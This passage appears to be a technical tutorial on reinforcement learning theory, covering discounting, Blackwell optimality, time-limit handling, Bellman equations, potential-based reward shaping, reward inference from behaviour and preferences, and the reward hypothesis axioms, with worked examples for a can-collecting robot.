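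Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof that a finite MDP always has a Blackwell-optimal policy. The expected discounted return of a fixed policy solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in gamma, like x above. The difference between two policies' returns is another such ratio, which is zero either everywhere or at only finitely many values of gamma. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a last value of gamma below 1 at which the returns of any two policies cross. Above that value the ranking never changes, so a policy that is best there is Blackwell-optimal. For the robot, the best policy last changes at gamma = 0.526, and searching when high and recharging when low is Blackwell-optimal.

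Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is ill-suited to tasks without end. In the usual definition, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted return from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. Large systems instead use function approximation, a compact formula such as a neural network that covers many states together and can't represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may have the highest return from some states and another from others, in which case the definition doesn't identify a best policy.

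If the robot's battery gauge breaks and it has to choose between always searching and always waiting, neither policy is better from both states. At gamma = 0.5, always searching has an expected return of 3.73 from a high battery and 1.07 from a low one, while always waiting has an expected return of 2 from either.

One solution is to average the discounted return over the states, but Naik and colleagues object to the obvious weights. Weighting by the starting distribution favours states that a long-lived agent may never see again. Weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there gives the average reward divided by 1 − gamma, so gamma has no effect on how policies rank. For the robot that searches and recharges at gamma = 0.9, the weighted average is 10/11 × 18.35 + 1/11 × 16.51 = 18.18, ten times the average reward of 1.818.

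The usual reply is that gamma only has to be close enough to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) uses this argument to defend testing discounted algorithms and scoring them by average reward. The theory comes from Grand-Clément and Petrik, who define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, prove that it exists for every finite MDP, and give a formula for an upper bound on it.

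That bound has little practical use. For the robot, with probabilities in tenths, the true threshold is 0.526, but the formula gives a gamma about 5 × 10^−24 below 1, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) derive tighter bounds in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, but they cite earlier results showing that some models need a gamma extremely close to 1, with 1/(1 − threshold) growing like 2^(n/3) for n states.

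Naik and colleagues had already answered the reply on practical grounds, because the threshold depends on dynamics that a learning agent doesn't know, and most algorithms become unstable as gamma approaches 1. The robot example suggests one reason for the instability. With a low battery and gamma at 0.9, recharging is worth 16.51 and waiting one step before recharging is worth 15.86, a difference of 4%. At 0.99 the values are 180.2 and 179.4, so a 1% error in an estimate can reverse their order. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also argues for average reward and notes that function approximation may fail when such gaps collapse over long horizons.

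A tiny change in a policy can cause a large jump in its average reward. Suppose the office has a stairwell that the robot can't climb out of. A policy that never goes near it averages 1.82, while a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of falling in at each step averages 0, because the robot eventually falls in. Grand-Clément and Petrik say such jumps can make gradient-based learning inefficient. Many average-reward algorithms also need assumptions about which states can be reached from which, and some of these assumptions are very hard to verify.

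The objection is therefore strongest for large learned systems whose dynamics nobody knows. Someone with a small, explicit model can solve it for several values of gamma, compute each resulting policy's average reward, and see whether the discount changes which policy is chosen. If early rewards are worth more, as with money, an average that ignores timing is the wrong objective even for a task that never ends.

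### True endings and cut-offs

The four-step run has a return of 2.099 only if it really ended there, for example because the office closed for good and someone switched the robot off. If the simulator instead stops every run after four steps, the robot was still in the office with a full battery and would have gone on collecting cans. Under the best policy, the expected return from a high battery at gamma = 0.9 is x = 2/0.109 = 18.35. The rewards after the cutoff begin at step 4, so they add 0.9^4 × 18.35, or about 12.0, which brings the full expected return to about 14.1.

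Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to treat the two cases. If the time limit is part of the task, the future after it is worth 0, but the state has to include the time remaining. For example, when the robot has a low battery and one or two steps left, its best action is to wait, because it wouldn't have time to make up the reward it loses by recharging. With three steps left, recharging is better than waiting (3.34 against 2.71 at gamma = 0.9). The best action depends on the time remaining as well as the battery level, so a state that leaves out the time isn't Markov.

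If the time limit is only a convenience of training, the agent should add the value of the last state:

G = r_0 + gamma × r_1 + … + gamma^(H−1) × r_{H−1} + gamma^H × v(s_H).

Here v(s_H) is the expected return from the state where the run was cut off. During learning it is an estimate, and using such an estimate is called bootstrapping. For the robot's last step, waiting on a high battery, the learning target is 1 if the run ended and 1 + 0.9 × 18.35 ≈ 17.5 if it was cut off. A program that confuses the two cases will average both targets for the same state and action.

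Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner, a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. An agent that treated the limit as an ordinary ending and couldn't observe the time remaining always headed for the nearer goal, even when it didn't have enough time to reach it. When such an agent could observe the time remaining, it stayed where it was if time was too short. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is right if the limit isn't part of the task.

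Similar differences appeared in simulated robots. A one-legged hopper with a clock learned to throw itself forwards just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. Another hopper trained on runs of only 200 steps, bootstrapping at the end of each one, and learned to keep going for at least a million steps. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later supported them. It reports significant improvements from treating time limits as non-terminal, especially for the simulated walkers that reached the limit most often.

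At the time, Gym, OpenAI's library of test environments, wrapped each environment in code that terminated episodes at the time limit, and Pardo and colleagues had to remove this wrapper. Gym later replaced its single end-of-episode flag with two, which its successor Gymnasium keeps. "Terminated" marks an ending within the task, and "truncated" marks a cut-off from outside. Learning code should add the tail when a run is truncated and omit it when a run is terminated. Programs often combine the flags to decide when to reset the environment, which is harmless, but using the combined flag to decide whether to add the tail repeats the old error of omitting it from truncated runs. If the deadline belongs to the task, the modeller should report it as a termination and include the clock in the state.

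### Signs of a wrong choice

In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a designer gives a maze-running robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. The robot shows no improvement. Every escape has a return of 1, however many steps it takes, so once the robot escapes reliably, it can't increase its return by escaping faster. With a discount of 0.9, a ten-step escape would have a return of 0.9^9 ≈ 0.39 and a twenty-step escape 0.9^19 ≈ 0.14. A reward of −1 for every step would also give shorter escapes higher returns, without any discount.

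Discounting trades speed against the chance of success. At gamma = 0.9, a route that gets out in five steps with probability 0.7, and otherwise never gets out, has an expected score of 0.46. This beats the 0.39 of a route that always gets out in ten steps. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats tasks in which the only reward comes at the end. If all episodes have the same length, the discount multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. If success ends the episode early, a gamma of at least (1 − xi)^(1/H) keeps the bias from discounting to at most xi, where H is the maximum number of steps. For 100 steps and a bias of at most 0.01, gamma must be at least about 0.9999.

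Runs can also be too short because of the discount. In *ProCredit* (2026), discounting led language-model agents to take fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns.

Pole-balancing, another example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, shows why the reward, gamma and the choice between episodes and a continuing task must be considered together. The agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. If each attempt is an episode with a reward of 1 per step and no discount, the return is the number of steps until the pole falls, so longer attempts score higher. If the task is continuing, with a reward of −1 for each fall, 0 otherwise and a discount, a later fall lowers the return less. Combining this second reward with undiscounted episodes that end when the pole falls removes the incentive to delay a fall, because every attempt that ends in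 a fall returns −1, however long the pole stayed up.

Even with a discount, the penalty can shrink too quickly. At gamma = 0.9, a fall on the tenth step lowers the return by 0.39, while a fall on the hundredth lowers it by only 0.00003. Balancing for two hundred steps then gives almost the same return as balancing for one hundred. If the agent learns to balance for a few dozen steps and then stops improving, the designer should try a gamma closer to 1 before changing the reward.

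## Ranking policies by expected return

A return scores one run, but a policy can produce many different runs. The usual score for a policy is its expected return, the average of the returns of all possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities:

J(pi) = sum over trajectories of Pr(trajectory) × G(trajectory).

Because J is a mean, it takes no account of how widely the returns spread.

Suppose the can-collecting robot starts with a low battery, always searches and stops after two steps. With gamma at 0.9, four trajectories are possible.

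| Battery levels | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| low, low, low | 0.36 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 |
| low, low, high | 0.24 | 2 + 0.9 × (−3) = −0.7 |
| low, high, high | 0.36 | −3 + 0.9 × 2 = −1.2 |
| low, high, low | 0.04 | −3 + 0.9 × 2 = −1.2 |

The expected return is 0.36 × 3.8 + 0.24 × (−0.7) + 0.4 × (−1.2) = 0.72. Each further search doubles the number of trajectories, so a run of 76 steps has about 7.6 × 10^22 of them. Computing the expected return for long runs therefore requires a method that doesn't list every trajectory.

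### Values and the Bellman equation

The value of a state s under a policy pi, v_pi(s), is the expected return of a run that starts in s and follows pi. The value of an action, q_pi(s,a), is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s, even if pi prescribes a different one, and follows pi afterwards. J(pi) is the average of v_pi(s) over the distribution of starting states.

The recursion G_t = r_t + gamma × G_{t+1} splits a return into its first reward and the rest. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. The environment moves to s' with probability P(s'|s,a), and the reward is R(s,a,s'). By the Markov property, the expected return from then on depends only on s', so it is v_pi(s'). Averaging over s' gives

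q_pi(s,a) = sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) × [R(s,a,s') + gamma × v_pi(s')].

The policy picks action a with probability pi(a|s), so

v_pi(s) = sum over a of pi(a|s) × q_pi(s,a).

Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation for pi, which links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. A model with n states has n of these linear equations, and they have exactly one solution when gamma is below 1.

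A state's value can be lower than the reward available there. In a grid example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, every move out of one special square gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the edge of the grid, where each attempt to leave the grid gives a reward of −1. If the agent moves at random and gamma is 0.9, the special square has a value of 8.8, because the agent is likely to run into the edge afterwards. Under the best policy, the agent returns directly to the special square for another 10, and the square's value is 24.4.

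### Solving the robot by hand

If the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, the Bellman equations at gamma = 0.9 are

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.9 × v(high) + 0.1 × v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high).

Their solution is the pair of values found earlier, v(high) = 18.35 and v(low) = 16.51. If the robot searches in both states, the first equation stays the same and the second becomes

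v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.6 × v(low) + 0.4 × v(high)].

This gives v(low) = (0.36/0.46) v(high), and the solution is v(high) = 16.73 and v(low) = 13.09. The same method gives the values of the other four deterministic policies.

| Battery high | Battery low | v(high) | v(low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | recharge | 18.35 | 16.51 |
| search | search | 16.73 | 13.09 |
| search | wait | 15.26 | 10 |
| wait | wait | 10 | 10 |
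| wait | recharge | 10 | 9 |
| wait | search | 10 | 7.83 |

Each policy in the table is at least as good in both states as every policy below it. Policies can't always be ordered like this, as the broken battery gauge example showed. The single number J leaves out some of the differences between states. If every run starts with a high battery, the last three policies all have J = 10, because a robot that waits on a high battery never reaches a low one.

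Counting discounted visits gives the same values. The total for each state and action is the sum, over all steps t, of gamma^t times the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at step t. Szepesvári's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* call these totals the discounted occupancy measure. Starting from a high battery, the search-and-recharge policy has totals of 9.174 for searching and 0.826 for recharging, which add up to 1/(1 − gamma) = 10. Multiplying each total by its average reward r(s,a) and adding the results gives 9.174 × 2 + 0.826 × 0 = 18.35. Always searching has totals of 8.364 on a high battery and 1.636 on a low one, which gives 8.364 × 2 + 1.636 × 0 = 16.73. Once a policy's totals are known, rescoring it under a new reward function takes one multiplication per state and action.

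### The equation for the best policy

Let v*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s. The agent can do no better than to take the best first action and then continue in the best way, so the average over the policy's actions becomes a maximum:

v*(s) = max over a of sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) × [R(s,a,s') + gamma × v*(s')].

This is the Bellman optimality equation. We can test whether a policy is best by computing the value of taking each available action once and following the policy afterwards. The results for the search-and-recharge policy are as follows.

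| State | First action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | policy's own choice | 18.35 |
| high | wait | 1 + 0.9 × 18.35 | 17.51 |
| low | recharge | policy's own choice | 16.51 |
| low | wait | 1 + 0.9 × 16.51 | 15.86 |
| low | search | 0 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 16.51 + 0.4 × 18.35) | 15.52 |

No change to a single action raises the value, so the policy's values satisfy the optimality equation. The values of always searching don't satisfy it, because recharging once on a low battery and then going back to always searching raises the expected return from 13.09 to 0.9 × 16.73 = 15.05. Making that change permanent is one round of Howard's policy iteration and produces the search-and-recharge policy.

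An agent that stores only v* needs P and R to choose an action, because it must look one step ahead. If it stores the corresponding action values q*(s,a) instead, it can pick the action with the largest value. This is why many learning programs estimate action values.

### Estimating values from runs

Someone who doesn't know P can estimate the value of each state by averaging the returns that followed visits to it. As visits accumulate, this average converges to v_pi(s). Separate averages for each action taken in each state converge to q_pi(s,a). *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls these Monte Carlo methods.

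For the robot, the return from a high battery has a standard deviation of about 1.1 under the search-and-recharge policy and 2.2 when it always searches. The two expected returns differ by 1.62, so one run of each policy could easily rank them in the wrong order. With 100 independent runs of each, the standard errors fall to about 0.11 and 0.22, and a wrong order becomes very unlikely. The runs also have to be long enough to capture nearly all of the return. By the bound in the previous section, stopping after 76 steps leaves out less than 0.01 of the return.

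The averages describe the policy that produced the data. If a robot always searches, the average return from a low battery in its logs will be near 13.09, even though a better policy would make the same state worth 16.51. The logs also contain no returns for waiting or recharging, so they can't show that recharging would be better. Programs that learn action values therefore have to try other actions sometimes.

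### Why a best policy exists

The check on single actions did not show whether a more complicated policy could beat search-and-recharge, such as one that remembers the whole history, chooses at random, or changes its rule over time. In a finite MDP with gamma below 1, these features can't raise the highest achievable expected return, because some deterministic policy that applies the same rule to the current state at every step is best from every state.

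The proof treats the right-hand side of the optimality equation as an operation T. It takes any list of guesses v, one number per state, and returns a new list:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) × [R(s,a,s') + gamma × v(s')].

Suppose two lists of guesses differ by at most d in any state. The rewards are the same for both, so the terms in brackets differ by at most gamma × d. Averaging over s' can't increase this difference, and neither can taking the maximum over actions. Applying T once therefore reduces the difference between the lists to at most gamma × d in any state, which makes T a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one list satisfies v = Tv, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting list.

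Starting from zeros, the robot's first rounds are as follows.

| Round | high | low | Best action on a low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | wait |
| 2 | 3.71 | 1.9 | wait |
| 3 | 5.18 | 3.34 | recharge |

After k rounds of value iteration, the remaining error is at most 0.9^k × 18.35, which is below 0.01 from round 72 onwards. With 20 states and three actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies to compare one by one, but each round of value iteration needs only 60 action values.

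We can get a policy from the fixed list by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the maximum, breaking ties in any way. The fixed list also solves the ordinary Bellman equation for this policy. That equation has only one solution, so the list gives the policy's true values.

It remains to show that no policy does better. Whatever action an agent takes in a state, and however it chooses that action, its expected reward plus gamma times the expected fixed-list value of the next state can't exceed the fixed-list value of the current one. Applying this inequality k times shows that the expected return from the first k steps, plus gamma^k times the expected fixed-list value of the state reached, is at most the fixed-list value of the starting state. As k grows, the second term goes to zero. No policy's expected return can therefore exceed the fixed-list value of the starting state, so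 the list is v*. Jamieson's course slides for the University of Washington also prove optimality by unrolling one step at a time. Szepesvári instead shows that, for any given start, every policy has a counterpart without memory that has the same discounted occupancy measure.

The proof applies the same T at every step, which requires P and R to stay the same over time. If the reward function at step t were R_t, each step would have its own operation T_t, and the best values would satisfy v_t = T_t v_{t+1}. A best policy would still exist for bounded rewards, but its choice in a given state could depend on t. A deadline has the same effect, as in the earlier example of the robot choosing between waiting and recharging.

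The other conditions also matter. At gamma = 1, T may not bring guesses closer together, and the proof for undiscounted tasks needs extra assumptions about how they end. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. In Szepesvári's example, action number a gives a reward of 1 − 1/a, so each action is worse than the next.

### Scaling and shifting the reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return and every value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, counting cans in dozens instead of singly doesn't change the best policy, provided that the rescue penalty is also divided by 12. A negative factor reverses the ranking, and a factor of zero makes all policies equal.

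Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if runs never end, because every return rises by the same amount, c + gamma × c + gamma² × c + … = c/(1 − gamma). If the robot's designer dislikes negative rewards and adds 3 to every reward, every policy's values rise by 30, and the best policy's values become 48.35 and 46.51. In such a task, the ranking depends on the differences between rewards, not on their signs.

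The signs of rewards matter if the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 per step until it escapes, with no discount. Escaping in ten steps has a return of −10 and escaping in twenty has a return of −20, so the faster route is better. Adding 2 to every reward turns the −1 into +1. The two escapes now have returns of 10 and 20, and the best policy is to stay inside. The preference also reverses with discounting. At gamma = 0.9, leaving after ten steps is worth 6.51 and staying forever is worth 10, whereas with the original rewards they were worth −6.51 and −10.

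The added constant stops when the agent leaves. If the modeller also adds 2 per step forever in the final state, leaving after ten steps has a return of 13.49, which is again higher than the return of 10 for never leaving. Both returns are then 20 above their original values.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, because a reward that arrives only at the goal gives a learning program little to learn from at first. Careless shaping changes which policy is best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

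Klassen gives a small model of the problem. Every move has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total. Without a discount, an agent can repeat the pair forever and collect more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before shaping.

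Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this repair. Choose any function Phi that gives a number, its potential, to each state, and set

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + gamma × Phi(s') − Phi(s).

The effect on a run of H steps follows from adding up the extra terms with their discounts:

[gamma × Phi(s_1) − Phi(s_0)] + gamma × [gamma × Phi(s_2) − Phi(s_1)] + … + gamma^(H−1) × [gamma × Phi(s_H) − Phi(s_{H−1})].

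The term gamma × Phi(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term between the first and the last. Only the two ends are left, so

G' = G + gamma^H × Phi(s_H) − Phi(s_0).

To check this on the four-step run with a return of 2.099, let Phi(high) = 5 and Phi(low) = 0.

| t | Transition | r_t | Added term | New reward | Weighted by 0.9^t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
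| 0 | high to low | 2 | 0 − 5 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | low to low | 2 | 0 − 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | low to high | −3 | 4.5 − 0 | 1.5 | 1.215 |
| 3 | high to high | 1 | 4.5 − 5 | 0.5 | 0.3645 |

The new return is 0.3795. The formula gives the same change without the table, since 0.9^4 × 5 − 5 = −1.7195 and 2.099 − 1.7195 = 0.3795.

In an endless run, gamma^H × Phi(s_H) shrinks to zero, so every return falls by Phi(s_0). Actions can't affect the starting state, so the expected return of every policy falls by the same amount. The policies therefore stay in the same order, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This holds for any transition probabilities P.

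Shaped values are not a reliable way to compare states. Under the best policy, the shaped value of a high battery is 18.35 − 5 = 13.35, while that of a low battery is still 16.51. The best policy is still to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, but a reader could conclude from these values that the robot should drain its battery. The individual rewards are just as misleading, since the rescue now has a positive reward of 1.5.

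Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task is a special case of shaping, with Phi equal to −c/(1 − gamma) in every state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also includes the converse result that any added term that lacks the shaping form may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the modeller makes further assumptions about the MDP.

The most helpful potential is v*. With Phi(high) = 18.35 and Phi(low) = 16.51, the average shaped reward is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for the others: −0.83 for waiting on a high battery, −0.65 for waiting on a low battery, and −0.99 for searching on a low battery. An agent that considered only the next average reward would then act optimally. A designer who knew v* would not need learning, so in practice Phi is a rough estimate of v*. For example, on a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used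 the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial action values are based on Phi makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. This shaping therefore acts as a first guess about values and does not change the goal.

### Potentials at the end of a run

When a run stops after H steps, the term gamma^H × Phi(s_H) remains, and the agent's actions can affect it. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two final states. A designer has assigned a potential of 1000 to the state that gives a reward of 0, and a potential of 10 to the state that gives a reward of 100. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1000 × gamma and 100 + 10 × gamma. If gamma is above 10/99 (about 0.1),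 the agent will prefer the state with a reward of 0.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 in whatever state a run ends, including when the run stops at a time limit. That state can still keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Leaving the shaping term off the last transition is not enough, because the potentials of the states just before the end can cause the same kind of bias.

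Suppose the robot has a low battery and one step left. Waiting earns 1 and recharging earns 0. Without the correction, Phi(high) = 5 makes the shaped rewards 1 and 4.5, so the robot recharges a battery it will never use. Setting the final potential to 0 restores them to 1 and 0. For the four-step run, the same correction changes the last shaped reward from 0.5 to −4 and the return to −2.901, which is exactly 5 below the original.

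If the simulator merely cuts the run off and the learner adds an estimate of the remaining return, the last state should keep its potential, and the estimate must come from shaped values. For the four-step run, the discounted estimate is 0.9^4 × 13.35, or about 8.76, which brings the shaped total to 9.14. The unshaped total is 14.14, again a difference of 5.

The same rule applies to the maze. Adding 2 per step at gamma = 0.9 corresponds to a potential of −20 everywhere inside. If the potential outside is 0, the step that leaves the maze needs an extra 20, not 2. Without the extra 20, the agent has an incentive to stay in the maze.

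### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Different reward functions can rank policies identically, so nobody can recover a unique R by watching what an agent does. This limits inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations. A robot that follows the best policy never needs a rescue, so its logs contain no direct information about the rescue penalty. Solving the optimality equation shows that any reward below about −0.52 for a rescue leads to the same best policy, so the logs would look the same whether the penalty were 0.6 or 300.

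Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward functions that have exactly the same optimal actions. One can assign any values to the states and then choose rewards so that each optimal action exactly attains its state's value, while every other action falls short by any positive amount. For example, suppose the robot's reward is 0 for searching on a high battery and for recharging, −1 for waiting and −5 for searching on a low battery. Search-and-recharge is still the best policy, but the next two policies in the table swap places because searching on a low battery is now much worse than waiting there. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole order of policies where possible, since a learning algorithm may never find the best policy.

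An imperfect demonstrator can provide more information than a perfect one. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(beta × [q*(s,a) − v*(s)]), where a higher beta means fewer mistakes. With beta = 1 and a low battery, the robot would recharge 52.8% of the time, wait 27.5% and search 19.6%. These frequencies show which action is best and how much worse the others are. Doubling all rewards would raise the share of recharging to 70.9%, so an observer can determine the scale of the rewards, but only if they know beta, because doubling beta would have the same effect.

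Even this observer can't detect shaping, because it lowers q*(s,a) and v*(s) by the same Phi(s) and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines R up to shaping and the redistribution of rewards among next states described earlier.

### Inferring the reward from preferences

If an evaluator's mistakes follow a known pattern, their comparisons between arbitrary pieces of trajectories can determine R exactly. Comparisons between complete runs are not enough, because shaping lowers every run's return by the same amount if all the starting states have the same potential. For example, if the robot always starts with a high battery, an evaluator comparing complete runs will give the same answers for the original and shaped rewards.

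In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, an evaluator prefers one run to another with probability exp(G_1)/(exp(G_1) + exp(G_2)), where G_1 and G_2 are the runs' returns, apart from a factor for the evaluator's reliability. How often the evaluator contradicts themselves therefore shows how far apart the returns are. A perfectly consistent evaluator provides only an order. If they rank run A above run B and run B above run C, the ranking doesn't show whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C, which is the kind of choice an agent has to make in an uncertain environment. Asking people to compare gambles between runs provides this information. The only things left undetermined are the reward function's scale, shaping with equal starting potentials, and the rewards of transitions that never occur.

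These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data sets are finite and that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Evaluators may also have more than one objective. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let evaluators call two runs incomparable, for instance when one is faster and the other safer. Existing methods commonly discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict between objectives and infer several rewards at once. The inferred rewards are then ambiguous in more ways than a uniform shift.

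Ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, with the exception of noise-free comparisons. For use in other environments, they recommend collecting data from several environments, because most data sources from a single environment leave similar ambiguity about the reward.

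Changing the discount factor can also make a harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose a program has learned the robot's rewards with an unnoticed shaping term, computed at gamma = 0.9 with Phi(high) = 20 and Phi(low) = 0. At that gamma, the best policy is still to search and recharge. If someone reuses the rewards at gamma = 0.99, the added terms no longer cancel, leaving a penalty of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 for every step that ends with a high battery. The best action on a low battery is then to wait forever, although with the true rewards it would still be to recharge.

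## Testing whether a goal can be written as a reward function

Many reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, but some goals have no suitable reward function. A designer who writes one anyway gets an agent that pursues something else. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that suitable reward functions always exist. He proposed that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number the agent receives.

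The claim is too loose to prove or refute, because "goals" and "well thought of" can mean many things. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes it precise by describing a goal as someone's preferences between outcomes. An outcome is either a history, which is a finite sequence of observations and actions, or a lottery that produces different histories with given probabilities. Running a policy for a given number of steps produces such a lottery. One policy is better than another if, from some number of steps onwards, the person always prefers its lottery. A reward function expresses the goal if its expected return ranks all policies in the same order as these preferences.

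Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. A designer can therefore test a particular goal against these axioms, and a single clear violation rules out a Markov reward, which is a reward function that depends only on the latest transition.

### The four axioms of expected utility

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty. In each, A, B and C can be histories or lotteries.

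- Completeness: given any A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an option.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery between A and C is at least as good as a lottery between B and C with the same odds. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
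- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function u represents them. This function assigns each history a number, and one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high.

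A reward follows immediately. If h is the history so far and t is the next transition, let the reward be the change in utility,

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t means h followed by t. Adding up these rewards gives the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a transition can depend on everything that came before it. Suppose the can-collecting robot's owner can only sell cans in boxes of six. The sixth can then earns a reward of 1 and the first five earn 0, although the robot does the same thing each time. Here a counter would be enough, but in general, as Bowling and colleagues point out, computing such a reward requires complete memory of the history.

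### The fifth axiom

With a Markov reward, the utility of a history follows the same recursion as the return:

u(t·h) = r(t) + gamma(t) × u(h).

Here t is a transition, not a step number, and t·h is the history h with t placed in front of it. The discount gamma(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ between transitions. If the same transition t is placed in front of A and B, the reward r(t) cancels when we subtract one utility from the other:

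u(t·A) − u(t·B) = gamma(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Starting with t can therefore shrink the difference between A and B or remove it, but can't enlarge or reverse it.

The fifth axiom, temporal gamma-indifference, expresses this equation in terms of preferences alone. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + gamma(t) turns the weights into probabilities. The first lottery gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + gamma(t)) and B otherwise. The second gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise. Under the axiom, the person is indifferent between the two lotteries. If gamma(t) is 1, each outcome has probability 1/2, and the person doesn't mind which history is delayed by t.

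For example, suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1, and t is a recharge with a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9. The first lottery is worth (1.8 + 0.9)/1.9, or about 1.42, and the second is worth (0.9 + 1.8)/1.9, which is the same.

To prove that the five axioms are enough, let B be the empty history, with utility 0. The equation for the difference becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = gamma(t) × u(A), and calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the recursion. Conversely, any Markov reward satisfies the recursion, so it also satisfies the equation for the difference and the fifth axiom.

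The theorem determines the rewards up to a positive scale factor. This is consistent with the earlier result that potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because the theorem's preferences cover histories of every length, with every beginning and end, and shaping changes some of those comparisons.

A designer can also work out the discount from preferences. If h is a history with nonzero utility, then gamma(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)] / u(h). For example, if one search on a high battery is worth 2 and two in a row are worth 3.8, the discount for that search is (3.8 − 2)/2 = 0.9.

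### Discounts that vary by transition

The five axioms allow the discount to differ between transitions. Bowling and colleagues take the varying discount from White (2017), and they credit Pitis (2019) with the argument that a fixed discount can't capture all the preferences people might consider rational. Each reward's weight is the product of the discounts of all earlier transitions. A discount of 1 everywhere gives total or average reward, and a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return. A discount of 0 on one transition ends the episode by giving every later reward a weight of 0.

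Varying discounts are useful when actions take different amounts of time. Suppose a recharge takes as long as three ordinary steps. If the discount is 0.9 per ordinary step, the discount for a recharge should be 0.9³ = 0.729. Searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one then has values of 16.08 and 11.72, instead of 18.35 and 16.51. If a rescue takes one step, always searching still has values of 16.73 and 13.09, which now makes it the best policy. A modeller who used 0.9 for every decision would wrongly choose to recharge on a low battery.

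### A goal that fails the test

Suppose the robot's goal is to visit the kitchen exactly once. Let K be a history with one visit and N a history with none. At the start, K is better than N. If the robot first makes a visit v, N is the better continuation, because v·N contains one visit and v·K contains two.

No discount of 0 or more can reverse a preference. If a history with exactly one visit has a utility of 1 and any other history has a utility of 0, then

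u(v·K) − u(v·N) = 0 − 1 = −1, while u(K) − u(N) = 1,

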